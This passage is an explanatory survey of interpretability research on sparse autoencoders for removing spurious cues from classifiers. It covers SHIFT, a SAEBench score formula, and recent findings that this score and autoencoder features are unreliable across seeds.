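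Autoencoders did help the researchers discover a cue. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature separated the two fairly well (an AUC of 0.82) but responded mostly to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a period. But the researchers could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over other text and looking at where it scored highest. An autoencoder's remaining advantage is that it splits a probe into parts that someone can inspect and remove separately.

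Rager, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, later helped turn it into a score for comparing autoencoders, which is now part of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests. A program trains a classifier on biased data, switches off the features most associated with the cue, and measures accuracy on balanced data. As *AbsTopK* (2025) defines it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

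$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

By this formula, the occupation accuracies in the SHIFT experiment give a score of 0.86 before refitting. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a widely used autoencoder for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored only 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500. The comparison is loose because Marks and colleagues removed hand-picked features from every layer, whereas the benchmark removes automatically chosen features from one layer.

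The score is also unreliable. On artificial data for which the true features are known, Chanin found that a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. With 500 features removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse, and the score fell as training went on. He recommends that researchers stop using it. Both low and high scores are therefore weak evidence about whether autoencoders can remove cues, including the high scores that *Aligned Training* (2026) reports for a new training method.

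*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an aircraft image classifier whose score for the correct class fell by only 0.098 on average when the researchers suppressed a single feature throughout the image. The classifier's evidence was spread over many features, so anyone removing a cue would have to find most of the features that carry it.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point, then matched features between the two. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the image model's output as removing its match for 12% to 70% of the matched features, depending on the model and the size of the autoencoder. Two people who follow the same procedure with different autoencoders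 may therefore judge different features and end up with different classifiers.
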